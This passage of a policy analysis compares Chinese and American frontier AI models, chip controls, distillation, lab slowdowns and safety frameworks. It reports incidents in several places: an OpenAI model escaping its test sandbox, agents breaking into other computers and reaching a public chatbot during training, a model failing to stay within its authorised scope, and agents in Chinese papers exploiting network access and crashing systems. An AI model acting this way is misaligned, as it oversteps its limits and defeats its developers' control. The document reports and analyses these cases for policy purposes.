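| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

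On the first three benchmarks, which are public, every model scores near the maximum, so there is little room for a gap. V4 Pro does much worse on the two sets that developers couldn't practise on, and on hacking. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, so someone who cares mostly about mathematics would find a much smaller lag. Its results call for some caution because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions.

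Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a shorter lag, but only for cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, perform like American models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched models four months older and V4 Pro matched one five months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one simulation, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

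A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI matched GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared a newer Chinese model with the leading American ones. On the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. In a test on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

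### Open and closed, Chinese and American

AISI's figure measures the gap between open-weight and closed models. This is currently similar to the gap between Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, and OpenAI has published the weights of some of its weaker ones. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the open-weight lag would disappear without any Chinese developer having made progress. The lag would grow, even if China kept pace, if Chinese companies closed their best models, which Anthropic thinks is starting to happen.

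Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months on average between January and May 2026. Its method favors open models. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counts an open model as matching an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher actual score, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores was eight points, which would be about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

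| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | best Chinese and American models | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | best open-weight and closed models | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | about 8 |
| AISI, mid-2026 | two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 |

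These estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, and Epoch warns that closed developers don't always release their best work. The American lead is therefore probably somewhat longer than estimated, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

Headlines often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny and doesn't show how long it would take to close. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% in October, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. Soon afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the best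 Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which works out to a gap of 28%.

Chinese models are now cheaper to use. At list prices, each attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. In 2025, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's earlier models were behind on cost as well.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. Low prices matter most to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network, however, defenders might notice the failed attempts.

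### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, DeepSeek claimed to have trained the model that made it famous for $6 million, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The claim is believable for a single training run. Epoch estimates that training V3, the model DeepSeek turned into R1, took about 3.4 trillion trillion operations. At a quarter of their rated 8-bit speed, H800 chips would need about 1.9 million chip-hours to do this, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. But this leaves out failed experiments, staff and the cost of owning the chips.

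R1 was weak evidence that China had caught up and that the controls had failed, though many people concluded both. DeepSeek reportedly used H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its success showed that the 2022 rules had let through chips good enough for frontier training, but gave little evidence of how well the stricter rules that followed would work.

The timing of R1's release also helped. R1 copied o1's approach of reasoning at length before answering. Developers teach models to do this mainly in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training took only about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 but would take 55% by late 2026. A company with few chips could therefore compete in post-training much more easily in January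 2025 than it can now.

DeepSeek's later models were further behind. V3.2, from December 2025, scored about as well as American models from that spring, a lag of seven or eight months, compared with one to four for R1. CAISI found a similar lag for V4 in 2026. R1 therefore looks more like an unusually good result than the start of a Chinese lead. The longer lag fits the view that the controls hurt more over time, but it may also reflect DeepSeek's small size and the far higher spending of American companies.

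It isn't clear which chips DeepSeek used for V4. Anthropic cites reports from the US government and the media that DeepSeek trained its latest model, presumably V4, on advanced American chips banned from sale to China. If the reports are right, V4 is evidence that banned chips are getting past the controls, but little evidence of what Chinese developers can do without American chips. DeepSeek is now trying to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware, so its next models may be a better test of that.

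### How distillation works, and how much it explains

Distillation doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. It goes roughly like this:

1. The developer gets access to the stronger model. Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.
2. It sends the model huge numbers of questions on the skills it wants, such as programming or using software tools.
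3. It keeps the best answers, for example the programs that pass their tests. Answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful.
4. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

Distillation spares a developer much of the work of discovering what good answers look like, but the developer still needs a capable model to start from and enough compute to train it.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all condemned distillation of US models, which means training a model on their outputs. The White House has published a memo on it, and a bill against it passed a House committee unanimously. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model and of having access to controlled Nvidia GB300 chips. Several leading Chinese companies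 deny that distillation explains their progress, but Anthropic also cites Chinese sources, including a former ByteDance researcher who calls it a shortcut. There is good reason to think distillation happens, but the accusers are mostly competitors or officials, and none of this evidence measures its effect on the lag in months.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so anyone copying its models would collect few answers to learn from. Moonshot may instead have put less work into hacking, or more into popular public benchmarks. V4 Pro doesn't clearly show the same pattern. It lagged by about five months on AISI's short cyber tasks and eight months on CAISI's broader tests.

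A proper measurement of how much distillation helps would compare two models trained in the same way, one with distilled answers and one without. Only the Chinese companies could do that, and they have little reason to publish the results. The next best test is to block distillation and see whether the gap widens. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and other American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning, which is reportedly causing problems for DeepSeek. But the rule on rented chips followed in November, so if Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

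### Would tighter controls produce a lead of 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic's forecast for 2028 assumes that governments close the routes to American chips and models. Some evidence supports the first step in this reasoning, that tighter rules reduce compute. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has fewer chips, and that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity.

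More compute does lead to better models, but the link is loose. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took more than 100 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out five months later and scored only about a point lower. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and companies use their chips for more than training a single model. Even with these caveats, a developer can clearly stay close with much less compute.

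The weakest step is converting lost compute into months of lag, and Anthropic gives no calculation for it. Chinese companies get about half their compute by smuggling or renting, so closing both routes completely would roughly halve their compute. Two rules of thumb for converting that loss into months give very different results.

- If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, losing half of it costs eight months. A lag of six and a half months would become about 14.
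- 80,000 Hours puts the current lag at six and a half months despite a 16-fold American advantage in compute. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling has gone with only about 1.6 months of lag. Another would bring it to about eight.

The first rule ignores copying, and the second assumes that copying stays as easy as it is now. The actual lag will probably fall between the two predictions, and closer to the first if American companies can stop distillation. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate, also within that range, that the lag could grow to nine months. American companies are also adding chips faster, so the compute gap could double again before the end of 2028.

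A lag can grow by at most one month each month, even if the follower stops completely. About 25 months separate the November 2026 rule from the end of 2028. If Chinese developers start that period seven months behind and end it 12 months behind, they will have covered 20 months' worth of American progress, or 80% of the American pace. To end 24 months behind, they would have to cover only eight months' worth, or about a third of the American pace.

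A lead of 12 months by 2028 is therefore plausible if the controls work well. A lead of 24 months needs more than that. Anthropic suggests that AI could speed up AI research, so that whoever has the best models and the most chips extends its lead. That could happen, but so far it is an assumption.

The chip shortage may also explain less of the present lag than supporters of the controls think. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and that Chinese salaries are about an eighth of those at the leading American companies. The shortage causes some of these differences, but some of the lag would probably remain if Nvidia could sell freely to China.

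### What a lead is worth once the weights are public

When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States should be before it slows down, nobody had a clear answer. The lead over the best Chinese model is also the wrong measure for some dangers. The risk that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals, for example, depends on how soon anyone publishes a model that can do it.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to publish in July 2026, can already attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gives it a way in. AISI describes the period before open-weight models match the best closed ones as time to prepare, when defenders can use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses.

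Chip controls could lengthen that period by delaying the Chinese models. They would help less once a model was released, because a criminal needs few chips to run one. A Chinese decision to keep the best models closed might protect hospitals for longer than several extra months of lag would.

Publishing a model's weights matters less if the danger is a new system that its own developer can't control. That danger appears first inside the leading company, which can still wait even if an open-weight copy of last year's model is available.

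## What American developers and officials have done with the lead

American AI companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for much more than three months. The lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model held the lead for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average.

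Epoch's seven-week figure only approximates the gap between the companies because it counts models. A company that replaces its own best model adds a change of leader without losing the lead, and a new leader may be only slightly better than the old one. Amodei estimates that a few months at most usually separate the American companies, and that Chinese models usually trail them by no more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On either measure, an American company that stops work will usually lose its place to another American company before a Chinese one.

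A company two months ahead of its nearest American competitor can wait alone for only two months, however far behind China is. If all the American companies wait together, they have about seven months, or 12 if tighter chip controls put China that far behind. So American companies can't use most of the time that chip controls add to the lead until they slow down together, and they may need the government's help to do that. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competitors who agree to limit their output risk breaking antitrust law.

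Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 because it thought the model too dangerous to release to the public. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog that is otherwise scathing about the company. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up part of a lead to be careful, but Anthropic was delaying the release of a model it had already built.

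### Why companies slowed down in 2026

Most of the slowdowns of 2026 followed an incident or a bad test result. The table covers the main decisions for and against caution.

| Decision in 2026 | Apparent trigger | China's place in the stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | competition | the policy refers to competitors in general |
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | a model's escape from its test environment | none apparent |
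| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments (August) | hacking incidents during tests | none apparent |
| Employees sign a letter on pacing (summer) | AI's growing role in AI research | they want an international effort |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit embedded evaluators (September) | the Hugging Face incident and AI's role in AI research | Amodei wants to slow down without losing the lead |
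| Trump refuses to slow AI down (September) | Amodei's call for a slowdown | winning the race is the reason |
| OpenAI pauses training again (September) | more incidents involving its agents | none apparent |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | poor results in internal tests | none apparent |
| Companies sign the White House accord (September) | unclear, but it came days after OpenAI's second pause | none apparent |
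| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | no incident, according to Amodei | a reason not to stop altogether |

According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, that prepares its newest models for release. Anthropic then said it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

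In late September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company did so to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". The decision was probably less voluntary than this account suggests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that TechCrunch links the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

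These pauses are weak evidence that a lead makes companies careful. A developer whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has strong reasons to stop them, however far behind its rivals are. Still, being ahead may have made it easier to stop for longer, and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like the caution that a lead is supposed to allow. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a planned October release because of a test result, but the report contains no evidence that it would have gone ahead if Chinese models had been closer.

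When OpenAI describes how competition discourages caution, it complains of making safety decisions without knowing whether "other labs" have comparable standards, and doesn't mention China. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies at a staff meeting. That month, OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training may therefore have been less of a sacrifice than usual, if OpenAI could use the spare chips to serve customers.

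### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. None of these companies has come closer to deliberately using a lead to slow development, rather than release.

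Anthropic has at least said how it is using the time. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has set up restricted computing clusters that should make its models harder to steal, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Better security would also help preserve the American lead, since a rival that steals a model doesn't need the chips to train it.

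The six-week halt is nearly as long as the seven weeks that a model typically spends in first place, but it is small compared with the recent speed-up in Anthropic's own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a year with a six-week halt would still bring 92 weeks' worth of progress at the old pace ((52 − 6) × 2). METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, and even 1.3 gives about 60 weeks' worth. Smaller-scale research also continues during the halt and will make up some of the delay, as Amodei acknowledges in a note quoted by UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

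The blog Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check Anthropic's original schedule, and that Anthropic decides when it has done enough. It adds that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before its stock-market listing. But the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company, although index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

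Anthropic has also started waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and nobody outside Anthropic seems to be checking that it waits. Amodei wants a law that could make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

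If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, three generations of models would set American companies back six to nine months, roughly their whole lead over China. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models and Chinese companies would have fewer new American ones to copy. But once a law like this bound every American company, the lead over China would matter much more, because the nearest competitor outside the law would probably be Chinese. Slowing that competitor with chip controls would allow a longer wait. The best argument for chip controls as a safety policy therefore depends on a domestic law that the United States doesn't have.

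Concern about China limits how far Amodei would slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also admits that Anthropic's strategy of being the leading company gives it more influence over its competitors' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

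Hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to show they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each of a series of capability thresholds. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower number is better. The proposal follows a November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step, InfoCom reports. OpenAI has published its own figures, which outsiders can't verify, and its proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

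### Promises and the White House

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This supports the claim that companies need a lead before they'll be cautious, but the competitor can be American. The leading company changes so often that Anthropic could seldom be sure of having a significant lead, however far behind China was. Anthropic no longer promises to wait in that situation, though the November delay shows that it sometimes will.

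That summer, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*). OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. Because the signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, a company could endorse it without slowing down.

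The promise of embedded evaluators, the first step in Amodei's plan, is more concrete. They would work inside each company, as supervisors do in some banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators. However, the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving them everything that "employee-like access" implies, partly to protect trade secrets. A company is more likely to wait if it can trust its competitors to wait too, and evaluators can't provide that trust without seeing the important research.

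The government could solve the coordination problem by setting the same rules for everyone, but President Trump has refused to slow the industry down. He responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

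On 29 September, he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures could make a company more careful, but they don't limit how fast it develops AI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligence, which goes well beyond what the companies or the White House want.

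### Race talk as an argument against safety rules

Trump's answer to Amodei reflects the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, which Abiri (2025) calls the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes OpenAI's warning in March 2025 of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He also cites a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed that year as part of a much larger bill. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China. Congress didn't enact the ban.

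In Abiri's view, the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true:

1. Going faster produces a lasting lead. He replies that AI spreads too quickly, and that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
2. Safety rules slow developers down a lot. He replies that good rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty.
3. Getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. He replies that it gives enemies better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and eventually produces systems that nobody can control.

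His third reply is the strongest, because building an uncontrollable system first doesn't protect the country that builds it. His first relies on percentages, which make the gap look smaller than it is, though a seven-month lead is hardly lasting. His second is weak because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, and OpenAI says its own pause was costly. A rule that applied to every American company would at least keep careful ones from losing ground to less careful domestic competitors.

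Like Rendall and colleagues' case against racing, this isn't an argument against chip controls themselves. Supporters of denial can even use Abiri's complaint to argue that a smaller lead would make matters worse. If politicians use fear of China to block safety rules, they will do so more successfully when China is close behind.

The timing partly supports this reply. OpenAI's warning came less than two months after DeepSeek released R1, when the measured gap was unusually small, and the House voted in May to block state rules. By autumn 2026, when the gap was wider, Amodei was arguing that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he attributed his change of mind about slowing down to AI's role in AI research and the Hugging Face incident, and the wider gap didn't persuade Trump. Abiri also dates this kind of race talk to 2022, well before R1.

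A bigger lead would probably weaken the argument that safety rules will hand victory to China, but wouldn't end it. Any slowdown that China doesn't match risks giving up some of the lead, so opponents can always call it a concession. Leavy (2026) did so in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* four days after Amodei's first essay, even though Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls in that essay.

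## Published safety commitments and laws in the two countries

Many supporters of chip controls assume that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, and that slowing them therefore makes AI safer. Anthropic argues this openly in its essay on 2028. It accepts that more Chinese researchers now worry about AI's dangers, but says their concern hasn't led to safety practices that match American ones.

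As part of its evidence, the essay reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Its text doesn't name the 13 companies or the study behind the figures, so a reader can't tell what counted as a result. It also gives no matching count for American companies.

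SemiAnalysis produced a better-documented count in October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm reviewed 857 models released since 2021 by nine Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu. It found published safety results for 31 models (3.6%), but only nine (1.1%) had them by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

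These percentages probably make the Chinese companies look worse than they are. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis didn't count a main model's results for its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its best model thoroughly and then released it in ten sizes would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, and it gave no American figure for comparison.

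It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind regularly publish tests for dangerous capabilities when they release a flagship model. Anthropic is right about this difference between the leading companies in each country.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, one based in Beijing, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is an average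 across domains, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D- |
| Zhipu (listed as Z.ai) | 0.88 (D-) | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D- | C- |
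| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- |

The index's text gives OpenAI a C+ instead of a C, but its score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, the value of a C+. The ninth company, Mistral of France, came last with 0.33. The index doesn't cover Moonshot or ByteDance.

The five American companies score about 1.8 on average and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. But Anthropic and xAI are two points apart, roughly twice the gap between the national averages, and xAI scores lower than Zhipu and Alibaba. So the assumption that American developers are more careful fits the three leading American companies much better than it fits xAI, which chip controls don't slow.

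The gap has also grown since the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic's score barely changed, while DeepSeek's fell from 1.02 to 0.47 and xAI's from 1.17 to 0.65. Two new indicators and a new panel member may explain some of these changes.

No company did well in the domain the institute calls existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and every other company an F. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". So on the danger that most worries Amodei, the American companies are ahead of the Chinese ones only in that they have done and published more research.

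### What the companies publish

A safety framework is a company's plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how the early American ones worked. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities during training and before and after release, and adds safeguards to match the risk it finds. If the safeguards aren't good enough, it halts development or deployment.

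The table compares the two countries on six items, mainly using the institute's evidence.

| Item | Five American companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | all five publish one | Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu publish none |
| Thresholds for action | seldom in numbers; Meta leaves some undisclosed, and nothing ties xAI's to its decisions | none published by those three |
| Dangerous-capability tests | detailed at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, partial at Meta and xAI | no frontier text model with published cyber, biological and loss-of-control tests |
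| Outside testing | established at the three leading companies, though not fully independent | state-backed assessments for which companies register |
| Incident reporting | OpenAI and Anthropic told the public about serious incidents in 2026 | serious incidents go to the authorities; technical papers mention lesser ones |
| Security of model weights | outsiders can't check it | outsiders can't check it, and most of the leading models are public anyway |

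The American frameworks are weakest where they should make a company pause. Like Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from pledges to do so. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have anything durable to replace it.

Even a firm threshold needs someone with the authority to enforce it. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without executives' agreement. Anthropic has a responsible officer and has promised outside checks on whether it follows its procedures, which is better than anything the others have published.

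American companies also do more outside testing than Chinese ones, but it often comes late. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. That order makes sense for guarding against malicious customers, but much less sense if the model itself might misbehave inside the company.

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's nearest counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, but it wasn't set up to test frontier models itself, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Companies can instead register for safety assessments by CAICT, a state-backed academy, ChinAI reports.

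American companies' openness about incidents is mostly voluntary. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that neither China's national rules of 2025 nor any comprehensive federal law in the United States requires a company to tell the public about a serious incident. He read Chinese developers' technical papers and found agents that had exploited network access their test environments allowed, and others that had crashed internal systems. None of the papers describes a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Such a break-in may never have happened in China, or it may have gone unreported.

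### Chinese promises and Concordia AI's research

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up teams responsible for security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that these promises closely resemble those made by companies from several countries at a summit in Seoul earlier that year.

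The signatories have done less than the wording of their commitments suggests. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Chinese industry renewed and slightly expanded the commitments in July 2025, but without DeepSeek. It also reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it describes compliance outside China as patchy too. One of the index's reviewers dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

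Much of what outsiders know about Chinese safety work comes from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. In July 2025, Concordia and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which goes well beyond the industry's promises. It sets red lines that no model should cross and yellow lines as early warnings, similar to the thresholds in American frameworks. The laboratory also tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities, according to the newsletter Import AI. So Chinese experts know how to write a framework and run the tests. But the laboratory isn't one of the companies with models closest to the frontier, and the index found no sign that Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu had published anything similar.

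Since 2025, Concordia has also run a monitoring platform that doesn't rely on company promises. It tests models from 15 leading developers in China and abroad for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports that, in Concordia's database, AI safety papers by Chinese researchers rose from a couple a month in 2023 to 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. This increase supports Anthropic's view that concern is growing faster than practice, though research often comes before practice, and the index's evidence stops in June 2026. Concordia's *AI Safety in China* has since reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and curbs on offensive cyber use of Moonshot's Kimi.

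Job titles and department names are poor evidence for or against a company's commitment to safety. In August 2026, ByteDance reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*, 2026). The department mostly finds, cleans and generates training data. Cheng, in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, calls it a data and security unit, since Chinese uses the same word for safety and security.

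### Which laws deal with catastrophe

China has more binding rules on AI services than the United States, but most of them have little to do with catastrophic risk. Since 2023, companies have generally had to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. The technical standard for that assessment lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Such standards increasingly include political requirements, according to research cited in HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

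Other rules require companies to label AI-generated content. Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the regulator found three ByteDance platforms had not labelled it properly. The rules on human-like AI services that took effect in July 2026 ban companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* adds that the final version dropped requirements that the industry would have found hard to meet.

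China's AI rules have given officials practice in inspecting AI companies, and the filing system lets them keep a service off the market. That could be useful in an emergency. But filing applies only to services for the public. A company that trains a dangerous system and uses it only for its own research doesn't have to file it, and people would probably first lose control of a system during this kind of internal use.

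TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, prepared the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the cyberspace regulator's guidance. The framework warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that its development may go beyond what people can foresee or control. It also makes promoting innovation the first priority. The framework consists of recommendations, and SemiAnalysis found no mandatory duties in it linked to what a model can do.

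In May 2026, three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China has started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first in the world.

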